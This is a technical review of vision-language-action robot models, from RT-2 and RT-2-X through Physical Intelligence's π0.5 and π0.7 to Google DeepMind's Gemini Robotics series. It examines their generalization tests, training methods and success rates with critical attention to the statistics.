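RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, but its web training roughly doubled the success rate in unfamiliar conditions. Most of the instructions in those conditions were like "pick octopus toy" or "move apple near stapler", where the verb was familiar but the object or room was new. RT-2 still failed about two times in three at an office desk, the hardest environment.

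The developers ran each instruction between one and five times, so differences of a few points mean little. PaLM-E's earlier training also included pictures from robots similar to those in some of the tests, though without any movements attached, so those tests were not entirely new to that version. The PaLI-X version does not have this problem and reached the same average.

### Symbols, reasoning and people

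The team also wrote 38 instructions that depend on concepts missing from the robot data. Each policy attempted each instruction five times under the same conditions. The team called the abilities tested by these instructions "emergent", meaning that they came from the web training.

| Test | Example | Trials per policy | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "push coke can on top of heart" | 50 | 11% | 16% | 36% | 82% |
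| Reasoning | "move apple to cup with same color" | 110 | 10% | 16% | 43% | 46% |
| People | "move coke can to taylor swift" | 30 | 13% | 20% | 43% | 53% |
| Average of the three | | | 11% | 17% | 40% | 60% |

The Taylor Swift test became the best known. In an interview quoted by Lee, team member Karol Hausman said this was when it "clicked" that web knowledge could connect to robot motion. The test is weaker evidence of that connection than his account suggests. Lee describes three framed photographs on the counter, so a robot that carried the can to a photograph at random would be right a third of the time. RT-2 was right in 8 of the 15 celebrity trials (53%), and a guessing robot would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The symbol tests are much more convincing. When asked to move a can near an X, a 3 or a Y, RT-2 succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93%), while RT-1 succeeded in only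 4.

The reasoning tests covered arithmetic, company logos, healthy snacks, matching colours, and instructions in Spanish, German and French. The PaLI-X version did worst on arithmetic, succeeding in 25% of trials, while the PaLM-E version succeeded in 35%. Brohan and colleagues attribute this difference to PaLM-E's different web training. They may be right, but with 20 trials each, the gap is 7 successes against 5 and could easily be chance.

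The team also briefly trained the PaLM-E version to write a short plan before each movement. When someone said they needed to hammer a nail and asked what might be useful, the model wrote a plan naming the rocks, and the robot picked one up. This combines SayCan's two parts, a plan in words and a movement, in one network. The team showed examples but did not measure success rates.

### Model size and co-training

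To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team retrained the PaLI-X version in several ways and repeated the tests on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments.

| Parameters | No web training | Web training, then robot data only | Web training, then both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 9% | 42% | 44% |
| 55 billion | Not tested | 52% | 62% |

Starting from a web-trained model made by far the largest difference. Without web training, the 5-billion-parameter network did worse than RT-1, which is more than a hundred times smaller, so RT-2's advantage can't come from size alone. Among the web-trained models, the larger one did better. The evidence that co-training helps is weaker. Co-training added 10 points for the larger model but only 2 for the smaller one, where it helped a lot with easy new objects but hurt with hard backgrounds.

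### New concepts without new movements

The developers did not expect web training to give the robot new movements, and they report that it gave none. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part such as its handle. It could, however, apply the movements in its robot data to many more things.

Semantic transfer means using a familiar movement on an object, place or relation that the policy knows only from web data. Moving a can to a picture of a heart is an example, because the robot had already moved many cans next to other things. Performing a new movement, such as wiping a table with a cloth, is a separate achievement, and web data does not help with it in the same way.

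The team also trained a smaller RT-2 for a tabletop robot that pushes blocks, then asked it to push unfamiliar objects. In the examples they show, the robot always went to the object the instruction called for, but it lacked experience of how pens and bananas behave when pushed. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was hard to steer because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass.

Google's publicity piece *Speaking robot* was less careful about this, saying that RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away trash even though it has "never been trained to take that action". The phrase may not have been in the training data, but many episodes of picking things up and putting them into containers were. Throwing away a banana peel is semantic transfer because the model uses what it learned from web data to identify the peel as trash, then performs a kind of movement already in its robot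 training data.

The developers attribute the limit to too little variety of skills in the robot data, but later results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *RT-Trajectory* (2023) tested several policies on unfamiliar tasks, such as picking an object up from a chair. RT-2 and RT-1, which take instructions in words, succeeded in 11% and 17% of trials. A policy that followed a path drawn by a person succeeded in 50%, or 67% when the drawing included height. The comparison is somewhat unfair to language, because a drawing conveys far more than a sentence: the person has already decided where the gripper should go. Still, it shows that a policy can fail to carry out a new verbal instruction even when its training data contains the motions the task needs.

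### RT-2-X and skills from another robot

If robot data sets the limit, one remedy is to use data from other groups' robots. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with more than a million episodes. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) retrained RT-2 on data from nine kinds of robot arm to produce RT-2-X. They converted the movements in every dataset to the same kind of numbers but did not align the robots' coordinates, so the same output string can make two robots move quite differently.

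The researchers then tested Google's robot on skills and objects that were missing from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a dataset from a smaller arm called the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of trials and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When they left Bridge out of the training data, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore depended on the dataset that contained the skills, and the rest came from the other robots' data. On the earlier tests with new objects, backgrounds and environments, RT-2-X did no better than RT-2 (61% against 62%). The extra robot data helped where the web data hadn't, which fits the idea that the two contribute different abilities.

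RT-1 had reported a smaller effect of this kind. Adding recordings of a Kuka arm grasping objects from a bin to the training data raised the RT-1 robot's success at the same task from 22% to 39%. Training on the Kuka data alone gave 0%, so the network seems to need some data from the robot it controls to make use of data from another.

Model size mattered even more for borrowed skills than for new objects. With a single camera image as input, RT-2-X succeeded in 14.5% of the borrowed-skill trials with 5 billion parameters and 75.8% with 55 billion. Adding a short history of images raised the small model's success rate to 44.4%. Without web training, the small model failed every trial. Co-training made no clear difference, as the small model scored 44.4% with it and 48.7% without. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that their robot data was varied enough to make the web examples less necessary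 at that stage.

RT-2-X loosens the limit in one respect, because a robot can gain a skill that nobody has demonstrated on that robot. The skill was still demonstrated on another robot, so it isn't new to the policy in the sense used here. The skills were also fairly modest. The project's web page, *Open X-Embodiment*, describes them as mostly about position, including cases where a preposition changes the movement. *Scaling up learning across many different robot types* (Vuong and Sanketi, 2023) gives the example of "move apple near cloth" and "move apple on cloth", which produce clearly different paths. This is good evidence that changing a preposition can redirect the arm, but putting an apple on a cloth is much closer to what RT-2 could already do than wiping or folding is. The researchers did not test a skill that was missing from every robot's data.

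## π0.5 and π0.7: unseen homes, then unseen tasks

RT-2 could apply familiar movements to unfamiliar things, but it produced no new movements. Physical Intelligence, a company whose researchers include Karol Hausman and Brian Ichter from the SayCan team, has tried to generalize further with a series of VLAs: π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. π0.5 did familiar chores in homes absent from its training data. π0.7 also did some chores that nobody had set out to demonstrate, and its developers tested whether it could do the reverse of what its demonstrations showed.

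### From noise to movement

In these models, a VLM processes the images and text, and a smaller network called the action expert uses the VLM's internal results to produce movements. In π0.7, the VLM is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and the action expert has 860 million.

RT-2 produced each movement as eight tokens, one after another. That would be slow for π0.5, which controls two arms, two grippers, a torso and a wheeled base 50 times a second. Each step takes 18 or 19 numbers, so one second of motion takes roughly 900. The action expert produces all of them together, using a method called flow matching.

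For training, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, start with a demonstrated action chunk a and a chunk ω of random noise of the same size. They blend the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

$$x_\tau = \tau\, a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network f receives the blend, the observation o and the instruction l, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. (Black and colleagues write this direction with the opposite sign, which makes no practical difference.) Training makes the squared error of the prediction as small as possible:

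$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert f_\theta(x_\tau, o, l) - (a - \omega)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated chunk to aim for. The policy draws fresh noise and moves it a little way in the predicted direction, N times over:

$$x_{\tau + 1/N} = x_\tau + \tfrac{1}{N}\, f_\theta(x_\tau, o, l)$$

π0.5 uses ten steps and π0.7 uses five. Suppose the right value for one joint at one moment is 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise happens to be −0.7. The direction is 1.5, so each of five steps adds 0.3, and the value goes from −0.7 through −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8.

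Often several movements would be reasonable, such as going around a bottle on the left or on the right. At each step, the network predicts the average direction towards all the demonstrations that fit the current blend, so the prediction changes as the chunk takes shape. If the random start leans slightly to the left, the demonstrations that go left fit it better, and later steps push it further that way. Flow matching can therefore represent different ways of doing something, as RT-2's tokens could, without dividing movements into bins.

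π0.7 is also fast, taking 38 to 127 milliseconds per chunk on a single Nvidia H100 chip, depending on how many extra images it processes.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 partly on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, web images and text, and examples that pair a chore with its next step.

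π0.5 divides the work much as SayCan did, but within one network. Given "clean the bedroom", it first writes a step such as "pick up the pillow". The action expert then works from that step, written l̂, and not from the original request:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{l} \mid o, l) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{l})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{l} \mid o, l)$$

The team took the robots to three real homes not in the training data and asked them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The robots succeeded consistently at these chores, which mostly took two to five minutes.

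To test how much the number of homes mattered, the team trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Every version saw the same number of distinct samples, so the comparison measured the effect of variety rather than quantity. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. On these chores, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. A version trained on the 104 locations without the other data did much worse.

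According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025), the full model chose the object named in the instruction 94% of the time when the objects were of unfamiliar kinds. A version trained without web data did so 80% of the time, and one trained without recordings of stationary robots in other homes did so 33% of the time. This is a little surprising, since a model would seem likely to learn the names of objects mainly from the web.

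The developers say that new skills were not the aim of π0.5, and its chores were new only in their scenes and objects. In later tests, the model also struggled with instructions that went against the habits in its training data. Unfamiliar homes remain a problem for the wider industry too. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that humanoid robots from another company, Figure, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure counted only fully finished chores, while Black and colleagues gave credit for each step.

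### What a π0.7 prompt contains

π0.5 received a request and worked out the next step. π0.7 can take much more. The table follows an example prompt from Ai and colleagues, with a description of a suitable picture added in the last row.

| Part | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | The whole chore |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | The next step |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the episode in time steps, to the nearest 500 |
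| Quality | 5 | How well the robot does the chore, from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot makes an error in this stretch of the episode |
| Control mode | joint | Whether the output numbers set the joints or the gripper's position |
| Subgoal images | The peeler in the gripper | How the scene should look shortly afterwards |

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the developers train on bad recordings. Imitation learning copies whatever is in the data, so developers usually discard clumsy episodes. Ai and colleagues kept failed demonstrations, along with many episodes in which earlier models controlled the robots, and had people label them. When they run π0.7, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, and they set the speed to match the fastest 15% of episodes for that task.

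They tested whether the labels helped by having the robot fold T-shirts and shorts. They trained eight versions of π0.7, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the laundry recordings and on all of them. With labels, the robot folded better after each addition of worse data, but without them, the added data could make it fold worse.

The labels also helped one π0.7 model match separate specialist policies at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The company had refined each specialist by trial and error on its one task, and π0.7's training data included some of the specialists' recordings. π0.7 has therefore learned both good and bad ways of doing the same chore, so a user has to ask it to do the chore well.

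Subgoal images show details that are awkward to put into words. For example, a picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to grip it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. The team built a separate model to make these images by further training BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters, on robot recordings, videos of people, and image-editing examples. The model takes the current camera images and the subtask, and generates what the cameras should see when the subtask is finished. The software starts generating a new set of images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, and the robot keeps moving while it is generated.

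### Why training leaves parts out

If every training example contained every part of the prompt, π0.7 might handle incomplete prompts badly because they would be unfamiliar. The policy could also learn another version of the scene shortcut and neglect the words. An image of the current scene and a subgoal image of the scene a few seconds later nearly determine the movement between them, so the words add little. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 trained much faster with subgoal images for this reason.

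The team therefore includes subgoal images in only 25% of training examples, leaving the policy with text instructions alone in the other 75%. In 30% of the examples with images, or 7.5% of the total, the team removes the subtask, so the policy has to rely on the images instead. The team removes all the speed, quality and mistake labels together in 15% of examples, and sometimes removes one at a time. The same model has to predict the demonstrated movement from whatever is left, so a user can later supply a sentence without a picture or a picture without a subtask.

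Random omission lets π0.7 make predictions with or without a given part of the prompt. Software can then compare the two predictions and exaggerate the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ai and colleagues used it to get faster and better movements on difficult tasks. They note that it would work for any part of the prompt, presumably including the instruction, but they report using it only for the labels.

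### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual descriptions

The first instruction test covered 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms, none of them in the training data. In each scenario, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying things away, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. The researchers chose cluttered rooms where many tasks would have made sense, so the robot could not easily infer the job from the scene. π0.7 followed a high share of all the instructions correctly, well ahead of both π0.5 and π0.6, an intermediate model from 2025.

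The instructions in this test were fairly ordinary, and the team says it is hard to know how new they were to a model with so much training data. The team therefore wrote some deliberately odd instructions about objects on an office desk. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all followed the simple instructions "pick up the spoon" and "put the spoon to the left of the fork". π0.7 did clearly better than the other two when asked for "the object I would use to eat soup" or for the fruit on the biggest plate, and it did better still with subgoal images.

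A robot grasps a spoon the same way whatever a person calls it, so this test reveals a lot about how well the robot understands language but almost nothing about its dexterity. This report classes such instructions as reworded. RT-2 had already handled such requests some of the time.

Some of the understanding behind the extra gain from subgoal images comes from the image model, so a user who ran π0.7 alone would not get it. Given the request about soup, the image model has to infer that the person means the spoon and then draw the gripper holding it. π0.7 only has to reach the state in the picture.

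### Dishes in the trash, food back in the fridge

In two further tests, the robot was told to do the opposite of what the demonstrations showed. The first test was clearing a table. In all the company's recordings of this chore, dishes went in a dish bin and trash went in a trash bin, but the new instruction was to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. For the second test, the recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and the new instruction was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. The company had collected no data of this reverse task.

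A policy is likely to take the scene shortcut in both tests, because in the training data the picture alone predicts where everything goes. In the test with the bins, general knowledge from the web probably makes the shortcut even more likely, since people rarely write about throwing plates away.

π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both reversed tasks, and π0.7 did much better. On the fridge task, Ai and colleagues describe the subgoal images as critical to its success.

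Both tests were scored by task progress, and the two scores mean different things. In the bin test, the robot sorted 12 objects and earned a point for each one it put where the new instruction specified. A robot that sorted them the usual way would score zero, so any points are evidence that the prompt changed its behavior. But they aren't always evidence of sorting. Seven of the objects were dishes or utensils, so a robot that threw everything into the trash would score 7 out of 12, or 58%.

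The fridge test is more forgiving because four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the robot also does in the familiar version of the chore. If it opened and closed the doors as usual but never touched the plate, it could score 67%. Only the two points for taking the plate out of the microwave and placing it in the fridge depend on the reversal.

Two explanations are plausible for why the pictures mattered so much for the fridge. One is that the sentence alone was too weak to overcome the habit. The image model turns the sentence into a picture showing where the plate should go next, and π0.7 was trained extensively to move towards a pictured goal. The image model's knowledge comes largely from web data, in which food isn't always moved from a fridge to a microwave. Ai and colleagues favour something like this explanation, crediting the image model's web training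 for its ability to turn the instruction into useful pictures. The other explanation is that the pictures supplied practical details, such as how to hold the plate and where to put it down.

The first explanation seems more likely. On several short tasks that were new but did not contradict any habit, π0.7 did about as well with words as with pictures, so unfamiliarity alone does not make pictures necessary. But pictures also helped a lot when π0.7 folded shirts on an unfamiliar robot, where the instruction did not contradict any habit either, so practical details probably contributed too.

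If the first explanation is right, the fridge test separates the robot's physical skill from its ability to apply that skill when instructed, which usually fail together. With the same parameters and in the same kitchen, adding a picture to the prompt got the robot to carry the plate the other way. The robot therefore had the skill the new task needed, but the sentence alone did not reliably elicit it. RT-Trajectory's results pointed to the same weakness, since its policy followed drawn paths much better than RT-2 followed sentences.

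The movements themselves were probably in the training data. The paper's examples of training labels include "put the ketchup in the fridge" and "close the microwave".

Ai and colleagues do not report results for the ordinary version of each task beside the reversed one. This is a serious gap, because without them we can't tell how much the habit still lowers performance. A robot that scores 90% on the ordinary task and 60% on the reversed one is still influenced by its training data, while one that scores 60% on both is just bad at handling objects. It would also help to know whether the robot failed by putting objects in the wrong bin or by dropping them on the floor. The developers tested only two reversed tasks, both of which they chose themselves.

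### New short tasks

With a single instruction, π0.7 could also do short chores that the team had collected no data for: pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping a ruler or headphones with a cloth, and spinning a desk fan or a set of gears.

Most of the four tasks involve new objects more than new movements. Physical Intelligence had listed scooping coffee beans among the things π0 could learn with further training, and the π0.7 announcement gives "wipe the counter" as an example of a training label. Scooping rice and wiping a ruler require mostly the same skills. π0.7 still improves on RT-2, which did poorly at wiping. The French press task may be the newest of the four, though pushing down on things must be common in a dataset this large.

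To find out what made these tasks possible, Ai and colleagues trained two more versions of π0.7, one without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and one without a random 20%. On the new short tasks they tested, removing the most varied data hurt performance far more than removing random data.

RT-1's developers had found something similar on a smaller scale, when removing a quarter of the tasks hurt performance almost as much as removing half of the episodes. The π0.7 result is better controlled, but it has two possible explanations. Variety may teach a policy to recombine skills in general, or the varied fifth of the data may simply have contained the episodes most similar to rice-scooping and fan-spinning. The team did not test which explanation is right by removing only the episodes most similar to each test task. That experiment would be hard to do because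 someone would first have to find those episodes.

### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

The robot did not complete longer tasks when given only a one-sentence instruction. Ai and colleagues report that when someone told it to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it made a few false starts and finished only part of the task.

π0.7 did much better when a person gave it one step at a time: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, close the air fryer. The team calls this language coaching. People also coached π0.7 through emptying an air fryer onto a plate and toasting a bagel, which involved turning a knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly when coached the same way because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

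Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions as training data. They recorded which instruction the coach gave at each point and trained a separate copy of π0.7 to produce the next instruction. With this copy replacing the coach, the robot did about as well as it had with a person on all five tasks tested, including the reversed fridge task and scooping rice.

Nobody demonstrated any movements during this process. The extra training taught the system only which sentence should come next, so the policy must already have been able to make the movements. Unlike SayCan's planner, the coach did not have to choose from a fixed list of skills.

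A human coach watches the robot and can choose when to move on or what to say next, so the coached results depend on the coach as well as the policy. Black and colleagues had found that choosing the steps well takes practice with the particular robot. When GPT-4 chose the steps for π0.5 without such training, the robot did worse than with any other method they tried. Removing a fairly small set of coaching examples from π0.5's training also made it perform considerably worse.

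### How new the air fryer was

Using an air fryer became the best-known example of π0.7 doing something it had not learned to do. The developers later found two related episodes in their own data and some recordings in the DROID dataset, but said these looked quite different from what their robot did.

The DROID recording is closer to the air fryer task than that suggests. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the clip in the company's own video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. With a sweet potato instead of the bottle, that would be most of the task. The clip shows a different robot in a different place, so π0.7 still had to transfer the behaviour to another body and another object. But RT-2-X could already use skills from another robot's data, and the air fryer result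 now looks more like a stronger version of that than like a combination of skills that nobody had recorded.

The team trained π0.7 on recordings of its earlier models at work, but sensibly excluded all recordings from tests of generalisation, so π0.7 had not learned from its predecessors' attempts at the same test tasks.

The developers also acknowledge that π0.7 does less well on new tasks. They report success rates of 60% to 80% for unseen tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had not done them before, compared with over 90% for many tasks in the training data. Those rates are good for chores without demonstrations, but the robot still fails at least one time in five, and the developers selected the tasks and ran the tests themselves. The gap means that π0.7's skills are not completely independent of the tasks it learned them on.

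### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

In the last group of tests, the team gave the same instruction to a different robot. Most of the company's folding data came from a pair of light, easy-to-steer arms. The team ran π0.7 on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had recorded other chores on UR5e arms, but no laundry.

With subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of trials and made 85.6% progress on average. The shirt started flat on the table, and a trial counted as a success only if the finished fold got full marks for quality. For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. With three attempts each and no practice, they succeeded 80.6% of the time and made 90.9% progress.

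The match is impressive but somewhat uncertain. With a success rate of about 80% over thirty human attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. (Thirty attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so the team must have used a slightly different number of attempts or averaging method than it described.) These were also people's first few tries on an awkward machine, and they would probably improve within an afternoon.

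π0.7 did not just copy the movements of the lighter robot. On that robot, operators usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape and position better. Ai and colleagues describe this as a strategy that emerged for the new body. It may equally have come from the UR5e's own recordings of other chores, since an arm mounted that way would often reach down vertically. Even so, π0.7 had to combine knowledge of folding from one robot with knowledge of reaching from another.

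On simpler chores, the results depended on which robots had supplied the training data. When the data for setting a table came from several kinds of robot, all three models could do the task on a robot that had supplied none of it. When the data for packing a backpack or stacking containers came only from the two UR5e arms, π0.5 did very badly on the smaller robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. Putting shirts in a grocery bag involved the largest change of robot, from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm. The people collecting the data had used one of the small arms to hold the bag open, which a single arm cannot do while it inserts a shirt. π0.7 did far better than its predecessors on this task.

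In these tests, π0.7 performed a skill on a different robot from the one people had used to demonstrate it. The goal, such as a folded shirt, was the same on both robots. The tests are therefore good evidence that π0.7 learns something more general than a set of joint movements, but they do not directly show whether a new instruction can redirect it.

### After π0.7

Physical Intelligence's list of releases showed no newer named model by late October 2026. Its main release since April was the beta version of a paid API, which lets other companies use its models over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) refers to these only as its "latest models". Customers upload recordings from their own robots, train a model on them, and run the result on Physical Intelligence's computers. Outside researchers can also train and run π0 and π0.5 themselves, because the company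 has published both.

The early customers include a maker of autonomous wheel loaders and a robot company called Almond, which spent four days using the API to get a robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers. Physical Intelligence describes a cycle in which developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Ai and colleagues hoped that people could prompt a robot instead of collecting data for each new task, but customers still demonstrate work that has to succeed nearly every time. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors that month.

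## Gemini Robotics: instruction tests and factory trials, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind, which built RT-2, released the first model in its Gemini Robotics series of robot models in March 2025. Its researchers have tested whether a policy keeps working when the scene, the wording of the instruction or the object changes. The company has also tried the system in car factories, where a humanoid robot reached a 96% success rate on a job the developers had trained it to do.

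### A planner and a policy

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes two models built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") is a VLM with extra training in judging positions, distances and grasps. Given a photograph of a banana, it can mark where a gripper should grasp the stem. The other model, Gemini Robotics, is a VLA that moves a robot's arms. Most of the VLA is a smaller, faster version of Gemini Robotics-ER that runs in a data centre, and a small decoder on the robot turns its output into movements. Each new action chunk takes about a quarter of a second to arrive but contains enough movements for the robot to make 50 per second.

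In later versions, the ER model plans and the VLA carries out the plan. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Gemini Robotics ER 2 works out the steps of a request, directs the VLA through them, and tracks progress until the job is done. Unlike SayCan's planner, ER 2 does not have to choose from a fixed list of skills.

The planner can also search the internet. In an example from Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, someone asks a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash, and the planner has to find the local recycling rules before deciding where each object goes. In a town with different rules, the planner would choose different bins for some objects, but the arm would make the same kinds of movement.

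The planner is much less capable without the VLA. The team had Gemini Robotics-ER control a two-armed robot by writing programs, as in Code as Policies. In simulation, it succeeded in 53% of trials across seven tasks, about twice the rate of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a real robot, it failed all nine attempts to fold a dress, mostly because its grasps weren't precise enough. When the team added ten demonstrations of the movement to its prompt, it succeeded in five of nine attempts.

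### Changing the picture, the words or the movement

The team trained the first VLA on thousands of hours of demonstrations it had collected over a year on two-armed ALOHA 2 robots. It compared the VLA with its own version of π0, which did better than the public one, and with a diffusion policy, which turns noise into movements by a method related to flow matching. All three were trained on the same mixture of data, so the comparison mostly measures differences between the models. Gemini Robotics had the advantage of a larger VLM running in a data centre, whereas each baseline ran on a single workstation graphics card.

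The main test of generalisation had 85 tasks. A fifth of them were familiar, and the rest changed one of three things.

| Change | Share of tasks | Familiar version | Changed version | Closest of the six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 28% | Putting grapes in a grey box | The same job with extra objects, another background or different lighting | New scene |
| Instruction | 28% | "Put the top left green grapes into the right compartment of the grey box" | The same request with typing errors, in Spanish, or in other words | Reworded |
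| Action | 24% | Folding a small dress | Folding a medium or extra-small dress | New object |

The action category also included familiar objects in new starting positions, such as toy bricks that the robot had to put in a bag.

Gemini Robotics made more progress than both baselines on all three kinds of change. The gaps were widest when the target object looked different or the instruction was in a new language, where the baselines failed almost completely and Gemini Robotics still made some progress. The team suspects that the model's stronger vision-language model (VLM) and varied training data explain the difference.

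The baselines' failure in a new language is informative, because a policy that took the scene shortcut and ignored the words would do equally well in Spanish. These policies therefore seem to have used the instruction, but only in a form close to the one they had learned. (The unfamiliar text may also have disrupted their movements in some other way.)

The action tests are easier than their name suggests. The team's definition covers both adapting learned movements and producing new ones, but its examples are all adaptations. For example, a robot folding a medium dress has to reach further than it did with a small one, but the task is the same. A new movement would be rotating a bottle when the robot has only picked bottles up. The instruction tests have a similar limit, because each new wording asks for the same result as the old one. They measure whether a policy can handle unusual phrasing,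 but give little evidence of whether it can follow an instruction to do something different.

A separate test of 25 instructions in five scenes comes closer to that, since each scene had an average of five instructions. The instructions were precise. One was "Place the blue clip to the right of the yellow sticky notes," and another asked the robot to put toothpaste in the bottom compartment of a caddy. The π0 version went to the right object when the object was familiar, but it struggled with descriptions like "top black container" and failed with unfamiliar objects. Gemini Robotics did better than both baselines in the harder scenes. The published examples all involve picking things up and putting them somewhere, so the instructions varied the object and destination more than the type of movement.

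### Reasoning in words before moving

With Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, the VLA began to write out its reasoning in words before moving. π0.5 already wrote out its next step, but Gemini Robotics 1.5 can reason at several levels of detail. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the VLA can divide a long task into short segments that the robot can carry out, which also helps it handle new tasks and changed surroundings.

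The team had tested a similar idea on the first version. It relabelled existing robot recordings with intermediate reasoning and trained the VLA further on them. The new variant could predict each arm's path over the next second and then convert that path into movements. The researchers compared it with the ordinary VLA on tasks that changed the visual scene, the instruction's wording and the required movement all at once.

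In one task, the robot had to "sort the bottom right mouse into the matching pile", which meant putting a white toy mouse with other white ones rather than with brown or grey ones. Neither the mice nor sorting by colour appeared in the training labels. Other instructions referred to "the Japanese fish delicacy" or the smallest can of Coke. The tasks fell into three groups, which required a step of reasoning, general knowledge, or an understanding of space. The ordinary VLA did reasonably well, but the reasoning variant had a much higher success rate in all three.

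This is good evidence that the VLA already had some physical abilities it could not reliably apply. The extra training reused old recordings, so the robot gained no new demonstrations of sorting mice. It learned to use an intermediate step between the instruction and the movement, much as π0.7 does with a picture of the next subgoal and RT-Trajectory did with a drawn path. Part of the gain could come from training for longer, and a third version trained further on the old labels would have tested that.

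Written reasoning also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the VLA writes that it will pick up the sushi and then drops it, the developers have evidence that it identified the right object. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can write a sensible step and then make a movement that doesn't match it.

### Gemini Robotics 2: difficult work for hands

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and placed it in the bin.

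Success rates for handling objects varied widely. Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of trials, tied a trash bag in 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's summary of Google DeepMind's figures, gives a rate of 36% for screwing a bulb in with the same robot and five-fingered hand used for unscrewing. Another robot, with a simpler two-fingered gripper, completed precise insertions in 89.6% of trials.

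The robot presumably understood both light-bulb requests equally well, but screwing a bulb in is harder than unscrewing it because the robot must keep the bulb aligned while turning it. Low scores like these are probably failures of dexterity, so they are weak evidence about how well the robot understands language. π0.7 had the opposite problem with the fridge, where it could make the movements but did not reliably make them when instructed.

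Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was still a distant goal. He also said that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Parada reports that a smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a completely new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is far fewer than RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations, but someone still has to demonstrate tasks on the new robot.

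### 200 tasks and a car factory

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners on November 10, 2026, after evaluating it on more than 200 real-world tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that success rates rose 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

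These increases are almost certainly relative, so a 100% increase means that the success rate doubled, which could be from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. If Gemini Robotics 2 was the baseline and ziplock bags were among the tasks, sealing one would now succeed between 52% and 80% of the time. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity" with complex hands but gives no comparison with people.

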